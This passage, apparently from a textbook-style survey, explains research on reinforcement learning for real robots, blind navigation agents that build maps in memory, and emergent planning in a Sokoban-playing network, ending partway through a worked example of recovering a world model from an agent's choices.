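A robot could make up for the simulator's remaining errors by learning on real ground. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, tested this in more than 100 training runs on three machines:

- A robot arm had to find a cube with a camera, pick it up and move it to a target.
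- A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow commands for speed and turning.
- A remote-controlled race car had to park at a chosen spot as quickly as possible.

All three started with policies that worked in simulation but did worse in reality. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grip or lift it, and the car tended to overshoot its parking spot. The researchers had trained these policies with SAC, a version of which had trained the A1. PPO policies also did worse on the real machines, so the choice of SAC did not cause the problem.

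For the Go1, As and colleagues deliberately made the starting policy weak by limiting the robot's simulated forward speed to 0.5 metres per second, where the usual training goes up to 1.5. When they removed the limit and trained on 8,192 randomised copies, the policy worked well on the real robot without further learning. With only 128 copies, it did about as well in simulation but was much less stable in reality, so a high simulator score did not show that the policy had been trained on enough variety.

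SAC learns from stored records, so it needs much less experience than PPO and suits a real robot better. But when As and colleagues continued training it with common settings, the policies often got worse. They call this the "downward spiral", which begins with the critic.

Suppose the race car can brake early or late. In the simulator, late braking works slightly better, and the critic values it at 0.9, against 0.8 for early braking. On the real floor, the tyres slide further and late braking is worth only 0.1. The car brakes late, as it has learned to, and skids past the parking spot.

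The simulated car rarely skidded like this, so the critic has little data for estimating the value of each action. Suppose every action in the skid is really worth about 0.1, but the critic's estimates are scattered and the highest is 0.9. The actor moves towards the action with the highest estimate, even though it is no better than the others. This takes the car into even less familiar skids, where the critic's estimates are worse.

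The mistake also protects the original error. With γ at 0.95 and no immediate reward, the target for late braking is

0 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855

The critic therefore lowers its value for late braking only towards 0.855, which is still above the 0.8 for early braking, so training does not push the actor to brake earlier. Each adjustment for the skids also changes the network's behaviour in other situations, because they share the same weights. The car can then lose parts of the policy that had worked well on the real floor.

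As and colleagues recorded this process in a simulated car after a mild change to its physics. With common settings, the car's performance fell and the critic increasingly overestimated the car's actual returns. With their own settings, performance was stable and most of the critic's errors stayed close to zero.

### Giving the critic time to catch up

The spiral depends on the actor following the critic before the critic has adjusted to the real physics. As and colleagues work out how far this can push a single actor update off course:

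distortion ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e

Here e is the critic's initial error, q is the fraction of that error that remains after each critic update, and M is the number of critic updates before the actor changes. β is the actor's step size, and C measures how sensitive the actor is to errors in the critic. If q is 0.9, one update leaves 90 per cent of the error and 20 updates leave about 12 per cent. Increasing M shrinks only the mistaken part of the actor's change, whereas reducing β shrinks the useful part too. The formula is an approximation that assumes the critic is already fairly close to the right answer and improves with every update.

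On the real machines, As and colleagues updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates and gave it a smaller step size. This improved the policy on all three machines, whereas the common arrangement, with equally frequent updates and equal step sizes for both parts, improved it on none. Because they changed the timing and the step size together, these runs do not show how much each contributed. In simulated tests with altered physics, longer delays between actor updates made learning steadier on every robot they tried, and a second algorithm, TD3, gave similar results.

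The A1 had used the same ratio of updates, although its critic started with no knowledge to lose.

Old data can also steady the critic. If the critic trains only on new records, its data changes abruptly when the robot moves to real ground. To soften this change, As and colleagues at first drew half of each batch from earlier, simulated experience, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They had to phase it out because simulated records reflect the wrong physics and would eventually keep the critic from improving.

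They tested a version of this with data from earlier real runs. Each machine trained for four rounds, and from the second round on it could also learn from the records of earlier rounds. Learning became faster and steadier on all three machines as the records accumulated. In a separate test, keeping the simulator data also made learning steadier and more efficient.

If the old data is no longer available, the robot can collect real data by running its existing policy before it starts learning. The car did this for 5 attempts, or 1,250 steps, and the arm and the Go1 for 5,000 steps each. Without this preparation, the car and the Go1 got noticeably worse when learning began, while the arm still learned successfully. A fast-changing actor remained unstable even with the preparation.

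With the full set of remedies, the arm picked up the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including the time people spent resetting it. The car parked faster and more accurately after 20 attempts, which took less than a minute and a half of driving. Each experiment used three runs per machine, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

### Practising in a corrected model

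Dai and colleagues first train a neural network in simulation to predict the robot's next state from its last 16 steps. They then correct this model with data the real robot collects, and train the policy inside the corrected model instead of updating the policy on the robot. DayDreamer also trained its A1 robot in a learned model, but had to learn that model from scratch.

For each new condition, the real robot moved for about 30 minutes under 20 different policies taken from various stages of the original training. The variety matters because a model can be badly wrong about movements missing from its data. In one test, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed at once in the full simulator. Dai and colleagues then kept the amount of data the same and varied only the number of policies that produced it. The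 final policy's normalised return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320.

An over-optimistic model can mislead a policy, just as an over-optimistic critic can. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues train several predictors and subtract a penalty from the reward when their predictions differ. In simulation on slippery ground, the policy succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts with a moderate penalty, compared with 78 per cent with none and 60 per cent with a penalty ten times as large. They also limit each imagined sequence to two seconds. When they extended it to 20 seconds, small prediction errors accumulated and success fell to 13 per cent.

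On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial, both with a 15-kilogram load and on a plastic sheet coated with oil. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. Five trials give only a rough success rate, but the improvement is clear.

The result is a policy for one condition. In principle, a robot that put down its load and stepped onto oil would need another model and another policy, whereas randomisation is meant to produce a single policy for both conditions.

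### Learning to walk in shoes

Leaving most of a working policy unchanged may also help protect it. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot whose policy was trained without shoes in simulation. The shoes changed the weight, shape and grip of its feet, and the robot became especially slow at walking backwards.

Tsuruhara and colleagues froze the original policy, which has about 190,000 adjustable numbers, and added two small parts with about 5,600 in total. One part scales and shifts the signals inside the network according to what the robot senses. It can multiply a signal only by 0.5 to 1.5, which limits how much it can change the policy. The other part makes a fixed adjustment to the joint commands, which could correct a constant error such as the extra height of a sole. Both parts start with no effect, so the robot's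 first step is the same as without them.

PPO then trained the added parts for 30,000 steps, about ten minutes of movement. In simulation, shoes had reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67 per cent of its barefoot speed, and adaptation raised this to 93.5 per cent. The joint adjustment alone did not help, and the signal adjustment alone reached only 79 per cent. On four stranger kinds of simulated footwear, including skates and Japanese wooden sandals, the average fall rate dropped from 55 to 6 per cent.

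Retraining the whole policy for the same number of steps also worked fairly well, reaching 98 per cent of barefoot speed across those four kinds of footwear, compared with 107 per cent for the frozen policy with small additions. Freezing the policy therefore helped here, but it was not necessary to avoid collapse.

During adaptation, Tsuruhara and colleagues also simplified the reward to cover only speed and turning. When they kept the original terms for posture and smooth movement, the robot tended to stand still or walk too cautiously.

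They tested the real robot with a command to walk backwards at 0.3 metres per second:

| Feet and policy | Speed reached | Share of the commanded speed |
|---|---|---|
| Barefoot, original policy | 0.15 m/s | 50% |
| Shoes, original policy | 0.10 m/s | 33% |
| Shoes, adapted policy | 0.25 m/s | 83% |

After adaptation, the robot moved faster in shoes than it had without them before. Even barefoot, the original policy from simulation had reached only half its intended speed on the real robot, and practice there seems to have recovered some of that loss too. This comparison covers only one speed and direction.

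The robot needed no emergency intervention during training, partly because the program kept sending it towards points inside a marked area. If it had fallen, someone would have had to stand it up, so Tsuruhara and colleagues do not yet consider the method practical for footwear that causes frequent falls.

### Legged robots in 2026

According to Frey and colleagues, who reviewed the field in July 2026, training in simulation is now widely used to produce walking controllers, usually with PPO. Companies use four-legged robots to inspect offshore platforms, mines and power stations, and some have begun to deliver parcels. The policies that move the legs are small, with fewer than ten million parameters, because they must respond many times a second.

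Robots trained this way can also be fast. InternetUA's *Роботи перестали "думати" перед кожною перешкодою* (2026) reports that HOUND, a four-legged robot from the Korean university KAIST, briefly reached 6 metres per second on rough ground. Its policy learned in simulation to combine several ways of moving, and the robot switched between trotting, galloping and jumping on campus and on forest trails with roots and holes.

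Simulators still cannot reproduce some kinds of ground. Frey and colleagues mention plants that tangle around the feet and soil that gives way underfoot. Randomisation can vary only what a simulator represents, so a wider range of friction values will not teach a robot to free its leg from a bramble. Smith and colleagues' A1 robot learned to pull its feet out of deep bark by practising in real bark.

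Frey and colleagues also write that methods such as SAC, which learn from stored data, have not yet proved effective for legged locomotion. The A1 and the Go1 both improved on real ground with SAC, but the A1 learned a fairly simple gait, and the Go1 began with a policy that As and colleagues had deliberately weakened. Neither experiment showed that further learning could improve on the best walking policies trained in simulation.

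Engineers also cannot prove that these policies are safe. Methods exist for proving that a controller will stay within safe limits, but Frey and colleagues report that these methods cover much simpler behaviour than robots can now perform. They also require engineers to first define which states are safe, which is difficult when the robot's sensors reveal only part of its situation.

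## Blind agents that find their way through unfamiliar houses

An agent with a memory can avoid some of the compromises that the walking robots had to make under domain randomisation, because it can work out what sort of place it is in and adjust. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents without sight, hearing or touch to cross unfamiliar houses. The training was model-free and rewarded only progress towards the goal and arrival there, yet the agents learned to build something like a rough floor plan of each new house in memory.

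### The task and the reward

The agent is a cylinder, 20 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres tall, that moves through 3D scans of real houses. Each journey starts at a random spot, and the agent receives the target as coordinates, for example five metres north and two metres west of the start. It can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its only sensor gives its position and heading relative to where it began. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target using at most 2,000 actions. The researchers also gave it a signal that shows when the target is less than half a metre away, because without one it did not learn to stop reliably.

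The reward for every action except stopping is

r = d_before − d_after − 0.001

Here d is the length of the shortest walkable route to the target, in metres. A step forward along this route gives a reward of 0.249, a turn or a bump into a wall gives −0.001, and stopping at the target gives 2.5. Because d follows the walkable route, a step into a dead end gives a negative reward even if it brings the agent closer to the target in a straight line. The reward therefore provides information about walls that the sensor does not, but only during training, since the agent receives no reward in the test houses.

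Wandering mainly wastes the agent's time. If it walks a metre the wrong way and comes back, the reward it loses and the reward it gains nearly cancel. But with γ at 0.99, the bonus of 2.5 is worth about 0.92 at the start of a journey if the agent arrives after 100 steps, and only about 0.34 if it arrives after 200.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about two billion steps in 483 scanned scenes, using a version of PPO, the policy-gradient method also used to train ANYmal. They then tested the agents on 1,008 journeys of up to 30 metres in 18 other houses.

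### Finding the way by bumping into walls

| Agent | Journeys completed | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 46% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's path, with failed journeys counted as zero. An agent that walks 16 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 62.5 per cent.

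The wall-following algorithm heads straight for the target until it hits a wall, then follows the wall until it can get past. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to turn left or right, so the researchers told it the better direction each time. The blind agent took shorter paths without this help. The agent with the camera came from another project and had trained on a larger set of houses, so its comparison with the blind agent is only approximate.

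The blind agent spends most of its time near walls, although nobody programmed it to follow them. It has no touch sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to go forward and its position changes less than usual. It keeps track of collisions in its memory, a list of 3,072 numbers that its network updates at every step. From these numbers, a simple classifier could tell with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and ten of them were enough for 96 per cent.

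When Wijmans and colleagues let the network use only its latest observation, the agent's success rate dropped to nearly zero. This is expected, because a single position reading cannot show whether the agent has moved or is pressing against a wall. Performance kept improving as they allowed the network more past observations, up to about 1,000 steps, during which the agent walks 89 metres on average. If the agent only needed to remember its last bump, performance would have stopped improving much sooner.

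Cutting a trained agent's memory puts it in a condition it never met in training, which might exaggerate how much a short memory hurts performance. The researchers therefore trained other agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the agents whose memories were cut after training, but even with a memory of 256 steps, the longest that was feasible to train, they did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

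### One house or many

Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents that each learned in only one house, using the same network and learning method. These agents learned nearly perfect routes, with a path efficiency of 99 per cent, and did not follow walls. They completed every journey in the house where they had trained and none in a new one.

However, besides using a single house, the researchers also replaced coordinates measured from the start of each journey with coordinates fixed to the building. With fixed coordinates, (3, 2) is always the same spot, perhaps just inside the kitchen door, so the network can learn the right turn there. In another house, (3, 2) may be in a bathroom, where the learned turn is useless. With coordinates measured from the start, the agent reads (0, 0) at the beginning of every journey, wherever it is. The result therefore compares a known place with an unknown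 one. To isolate the effect of the number of houses, one would have to train an agent in one house with start-based coordinates, or in many houses with fixed ones.

An example shows why reward can lead to such different policies. Suppose every house has two doors between the agent and its target, one of which is locked. The table gives the number of doors the agent has to try.

| Policy | Left door open | Right door open |
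|---|---|---|
| Always try the left door | 1 | Never gets through |
| Pick a door at random each time | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Try the left door, then the right if it is locked | 1 | 2 |
| Use the door that opened on the last visit | 1 | 1 |

If the agent trains in one house where the left door is open, the first and third policies earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the third, which needs a memory. They behave differently only when the agent moves to a house where the left door is locked. If the agent trains in many houses, where either door may be the open one, the first policy fails half the time and the third earns more. Training then favours a policy that finds out which door is open.

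Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *ReLIC*, similarly found that agents searching houses for small objects learn to use their past experience only if the training is too varied to memorise. The researchers therefore placed the objects differently in each copy of a house.

### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in memory

The blind agent learns at two speeds. During training, reward slowly changes the weights of its network. In a new house the weights stay fixed, but the memory changes with every step:

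m_now = f_w(m_before, observation)

Here w is the agent's weights and m is its memory, a list of 3,072 numbers that is empty at the start of each journey. The weights determine what the agent does with its experience, for instance, taking a failed step forward to mean a wall. The memory records what it has found in this house. In the example with the doors, the rule "if it is locked, try the other" belongs in w, and "the left door is locked" belongs in m.

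By contrast, the single-house agent could store the layout of its house in w. That works as long as the house never changes, but the agent would need more training to learn another house.

Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train a network to carry out a second, faster learning process in its own memory. In one test, the agent saw small mazes through a simulated camera. It had two attempts at each maze and kept its memory between them. Training maximised the combined reward from both attempts, so exploring on the first could therefore raise the total by helping on the second. In mazes it had never seen, the agent's successful paths averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second.

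The fast learning was imperfect, as the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. When the researchers allowed five attempts instead of the two it had trained with, its paths grew slightly longer again, to about 43 steps. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, independently developed the same idea and pointed out that the learned procedure can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it.

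Duan and colleagues' network receives the reward as one of its inputs, so it can adapt to what earns reward in a new maze. The blind agents are given their target and get no reward in a new house, so they learn only the layout there.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied fast learning in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer receives a record of exploration in a five-by-five grid and then has to choose moves towards the reward. Every test grid had unfamiliar sensory readings and a new reward location. When the record included the reward just once, the network chose nearly the best moves. Even when the record contained only a roundabout path, it found a shortcut in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random moves. An ordinary Q-learning agent trained on the same records did worse because it had to learn each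 grid from scratch.

Fang and Rajan trained their network by showing it the correct moves, so their result does not show that reward alone can produce this ability. Elawady and colleagues trained a transformer agent with reward alone. In unfamiliar houses, it found 23 per cent of the objects at first and 43 per cent after 15 searches in the same house, with no change to its weights. An agent modelled on the one by Duan and colleagues, with the same type of recurrent network as the blind agents, stayed at around 10 per cent. Such a network can evidently support learning within one journey, but it was poor at carrying information from thousands of camera images across many searches.

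The ability to learn quickly also appeared late in training. After 157 million steps, the transformer agent did no better on later searches than on its first. Between 262 and 367 million steps, its success rate rose by 2 percentage points on the first search and by 10 after 15 searches. A test that allowed only one search per house would have missed most of that improvement.

### Giving one agent's memory to another

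An agent that succeeds in new houses may have a map in its memory, or it may be following a good general rule for getting around obstacles. To find out which, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment that Emil Menzel published in 1973. Menzel had someone carry a chimpanzee around an enclosure while it watched where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the route.

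In the simulated version, one blind agent walks from start to target. A second blind agent then begins at the same start with the first agent's final memory instead of an empty one. The second agent has been trained to use such memories, but neither agent has trained in the test houses. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first.

The memory seems to account for about 13 points of that 22-point gain. The researchers also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one produced by moving an untrained network along the same path. Both did about equally well, and the agent with the trained memory beat them by 13 points. The agents without the trained memory must therefore have scored about 72 per cent, already well above 62.9. This is partly because the second test left out journeys the first agent had failed, which by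 itself would raise 62.9 to about 66. The control with the untrained network also shows that a network has to learn how to store useful information about a house.

The memory was just as useful for the return journey from target to start. Like the rats that explored a maze without food, the first agent had learned something on one trip that could later be used for a different purpose.

Most of the improvement came from leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 journeys, 62 per cent contained at least one loop that led nowhere, and the average loop was 101 steps long. On journeys where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the first agent's, or 55 centimetres on the way back. Wijmans and colleagues take this as evidence that the memory includes guesses about space the first agent never crossed. However, the distances are small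 and would be consistent with an agent cutting corners. A tidied list of turning points could explain much of the result without a map of the rooms.

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, ran a similar transplant without training a second agent. Their agent, trained with a combination of reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, sees only the squares next to it in a ten-by-ten maze. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 unfamiliar mazes. It normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but about 50 when the researchers replaced its memory with one that matched the best route through that maze. Replacing the rest of the memory with random numbers made little difference, but scrambling the part that matched the route removed the benefit.

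### Floor plans and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues looked for a map more directly by training a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. The plan had to show the walkable areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. Two plans of equal size that share half their area would score 33 per cent.

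Drawings from the trained agent's memory were rough, overlapping with the true plan by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for drawings from an untrained network's memory. Some of the detail comes from the drawing network, which has learned what houses usually look like. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the drawing network often added a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. It would do this for any memory that recorded a long straight wall, so the agent may not have stored the second one.

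The memory also leaves out parts of the journey. Another network predicted the agent's earlier positions from it. For positions 100 steps back, the predictions were off by about one metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres when the network received the memory of a different journey. They were noticeably worse for positions on a detour. The reward probably explains this, since remembering a useless loop does not help the agent reach its target. Forgetting detours also helps to explain why the second agent's path was shorter.

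Whether this counts as a map depends on the definition. Wijmans and colleagues use the word for any representation of space that supports things like shortcuts. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who proposed in 1978 that the brain's hippocampus holds a "cognitive map", expected an animal with such a map to reach a goal from anywhere without being told where it is starting from, whereas the blind agent always receives its position. The researchers do not explain how the network builds its map. Still, a model-free method had produced part of a model, a record of where the agent can and cannot go.

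### Agents that can see

The evidence for maps is much weaker in agents with a camera. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test with an agent that had a depth camera, the untrained network's memory gave slightly better overlap than the trained network's, 42.9 per cent against 40.1. The trained memory scored higher on another measure, which gives equal weight to walkable and blocked areas, with 61.8 per cent against 53.1. The transplant test was inconclusive because the sighted agent already took such direct paths that a second agent could hardly improve on them.

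An agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember it. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a map emerges only when the task has no easier solution. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) offers a similar explanation for an agent with detailed visual input, whose behaviour looked more like searching for the goal by sight than following familiar routes. Sighted agents do represent some spatial information. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found that the agents' networks encoded which nearby locations the agent could reach and how far it had come from its start, neither of which requires a map of the whole house.

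Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*, argue that standard recurrent networks are poor at remembering where things are. As a simulated robot moved about, they gave several such networks its exact movements and the positions of landmarks. At the end, the networks could recall the type of every landmark but often got its position wrong, especially if the robot had seen it early. Adding a multiplication step to the network reduced these errors, and robots with the new memory navigated 23.5 per cent better overall.

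Yang and colleagues write that the evidence for maps in blind agents is limited to contact sensing, although those agents had no contact sensor. More importantly, the two tasks describe positions differently. Suppose a landmark is three metres in front of Yang and colleagues' robot. If the robot goes forward one metre and turns right, the landmark is two metres to its left, and the network has to recalculate this for every landmark after every movement. The blind agent measures everything from its starting point, so a wall at (0, 3) stays at (0, 3). The same type of network could easily succeed at the blind agent's task and fail at the robot's.

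### Exact positions and short memories

The blind agents also had perfect information about their own movement. Every step forward was exactly 25 centimetres unless something blocked it, and the position sensor made no errors. A real robot's wheels slip. If it judged its position from them and misjudged distance by 1 per cent, it could be 89 centimetres off after 89 metres, more than four times the margin for reaching the target. Wijmans and colleagues did not test how much of this error their agents could tolerate.

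Keeping track of position can be difficult even in simulation. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents with recurrent memories to find food and water and avoid predators. In each new arena, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned to food by direct routes. But they did worse in large arenas unless the researchers also trained them to predict their own position. The blind agents did not have to learn to track their position, because their sensor supplied it.

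The agents trained on scans from two collections and were tested in new houses from one of them, so the test houses were not a new kind of place. *Habitat* (2019) reported earlier experiments with the same simulator in which agents trained on one collection and were tested on the other. Only those with depth sensors coped with the change. Wijmans and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own results would hold for a drone in a forest, where there are no corridors or right angles.

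The blind agent's memory lasts for one journey. When it returns to the same house, it has to find the walls again. Newer systems keep what they learn, in different ways. In *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a large AI model saves maps and notes about a house between tasks, without any further training. This raised its success by 18.6 or 22.6 percentage points, depending on which model was used. *AllDayNav* (2026) instead continues training a large model by reinforcement learning after the robot has arrived, and reports success rates close to 100 per cent. Like the single-house agent, it stores the place in its weights, but it keeps updating them as the place changes.

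## A puzzle-solving agent that plans without being given a model

The blind agents remembered where they could walk. An agent with a fuller model could also compare plans before choosing one. Some of the clearest evidence that reward alone can produce this ability comes from an agent that solves the puzzle Sokoban. The agent is only minimally embodied, since it occupies one square of a grid, moves one square at a time and sees the whole board. It has no joints, momentum or noisy sensors, so findings about it may not apply to robots.

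### Pushes that cannot be undone

A Sokoban board has walls, four boxes and four targets, and the agent has to get every box onto a target. It can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the puzzle can no longer be solved, though the agent may keep moving for a long time afterwards.

Some mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose a corridor has only one entrance, with a target in the entrance and a box and another target at the far end. A loose box stands just outside, and one push would put it on the target in the entrance. That push would also seal the other box inside the corridor. The agent should move the loose box out of the way first, but to work that out it has to consider what is at the far end of the corridor.

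In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on a large collection of computer-generated boards and tested it on new ones. The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers keeps a list of numbers for every square and updates it using the lists for that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

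The training was model-free and used an actor, a critic and the policy-gradient rule. The network did not have to predict the next board, and no part of the program searched ahead.

| Agent | Boards solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network of Guez and colleagues | 80% | 99% |
| Large network with no memory (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, which simulates future moves with a model | 21% | 84% |
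| VIN, whose structure imitates a planning method | 12% | 56% |

Even the roughly 90 per cent originally reported for I2A, under different training conditions, is well below 99. An explicit model therefore did not guarantee better play.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from fairly little data and perform better when given more time to compute, and their agent did all three. They also asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should not be called one. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb, such as "keep boxes out of corners", might also pass a purely behavioural test.

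### Reading future moves from the agent's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal workings of an agent of the same design. They trained it for 250 million steps on eight-by-eight boards. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

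They looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers found the correct answers by letting the agent finish the puzzle and recording what it did.

The researchers then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict these answers from the agent's memory. For each square, the probe takes the 32 numbers in one layer and gives each number a weight for each of the five answers. These 160 weights are too few for the probe to work out a route by itself. As a control, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board that the agent receives.

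The correct answer for most squares is "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading. If "never" were right for 80 per cent of squares, a probe that always gave this answer would be 80 per cent accurate. Bush and colleagues used macro F1, which scores each of the five answers separately and averages the scores. The same probe would have a macro F1 of about 0.18 out of 1.

In all three layers, the probes that read the agent's memory scored far higher than those that read the board. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input helped the memory probes very little, though it helped the control probes a lot. The agent evidently stores its future moves for each square at the matching place in its memory.

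### How a plan takes shape

Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw the agent's plan as arrows on the board and watch it change from tick to tick. Some routes grew forward from a box, while others grew backward from a target until they met a box or another piece of route. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

This resembles bidirectional search, which saves time because the two ends meet in the middle. Growing a 12-square route by one square per tick takes 12 ticks from one end but only 6 from both. Sokoban suits the method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The network can also easily extend several routes at once, since the same small calculation runs on every square. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes planning in this type of network in similar terms, with some of the memory's channels holding paths and small calculations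 called kernels extending them.

The agent also revised its plans. On one board, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. On other boards, it planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. This suggests that the network represents the fact that pushing a box onto a target leaves no room for another.

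Bush and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate particular patterns, so the examples don't show how often each pattern occurs. The plans contained mistakes, more often in the agent's steps than in the routes of the boxes.

The agent was also tested on boards changed in ways it had not met in training. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it sometimes changed its plan and sometimes kept the old one. It also planned routes from boxes to targets on boards where the agent itself was missing, although on some of these boards the plan later faded.

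### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the stored plan and watched what the agent did. They built boards where the agent could take a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

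| Layer altered | Agent takes the longer path | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the longer way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each rate is an average over five separately trained probes, using 200 boards made by rotating and mirroring 25 originals. The random patterns, which were about as strong as the real ones, still sent the agent the long way fairly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route. Their results also varied widely from one pattern to another. But the gap in the third layer is too large for disturbance alone to explain, and the agent still finished the puzzle, which a merely confused agent would be less likely to do.

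### More time to think

If the agent is searching, extra time should improve its plan. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 additional ticks. Over those ticks, the plan in its memory became a steadily better prediction of what it went on to do.

They also built similar boards with sealed corridors of different lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14, or about one more step for every four squares. This is what one would expect if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push. There is no obvious reason why a rule of thumb about entrances would need more time for a longer corridor.

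The ability to use extra time appeared during training along with the plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read the plan in a copy, the more additional puzzles that copy solved when given five extra steps to think.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar pattern in another copy of the 2019 design. The benefit of thinking time emerged within 70 million training steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard boards and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the time to solve the medium ones.

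### Trained without a model, but not necessarily without one inside

The Sokoban agent learned without being given a model, yet its memory came to represent where its actions would move the boxes. Nobody trained the agent to predict the effects of its actions, whereas Wu and colleagues trained DayDreamer's model to do so.

Bush and colleagues call this an "implicit" model. It is narrower than DayDreamer's. The probes recover the routes the agent is considering, but nobody has extracted from the network a general rule for predicting the next board from any board and move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and preliminary signs of it in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

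### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned how its surroundings respond to actions if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The result holds for any network and any training method.

By a model they mean a set of probabilities. For each situation s, action a and possible next situation s′, the model gives

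P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′

A goal in the theorem is to reach a certain situation, or to take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several goals can form a chain that the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the chain is the depth of the overall goal. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

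The agent need not be perfect. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If f is the largest shortfall allowed, then for every goal up to depth n

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − f) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

With f at 0.2, for example, an agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves half the time. Given any such agent, the theorem states that someone who can see only its choices can estimate each probability p in the model with an error of at most

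√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

The error shrinks as the goals get longer or the agent gets better.

The theorem does not apply to the Sokoban agent. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, but a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The Sokoban agent also has only one goal.

### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that closes by itself. A push opens it with a probability of 0.7, which the robot has learned and an observer wants to find out. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

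- Turn left first, then push the closed door ten times, with at most k pushes opening it.
- Turn right first, then push the closed door ten times, with more than k pushes opening it.

The robot cannot influence whether a push works, so the best it can do is pick the more likely option. Its first turn shows which one it picked. The observer repeats the test with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | First turn |
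|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

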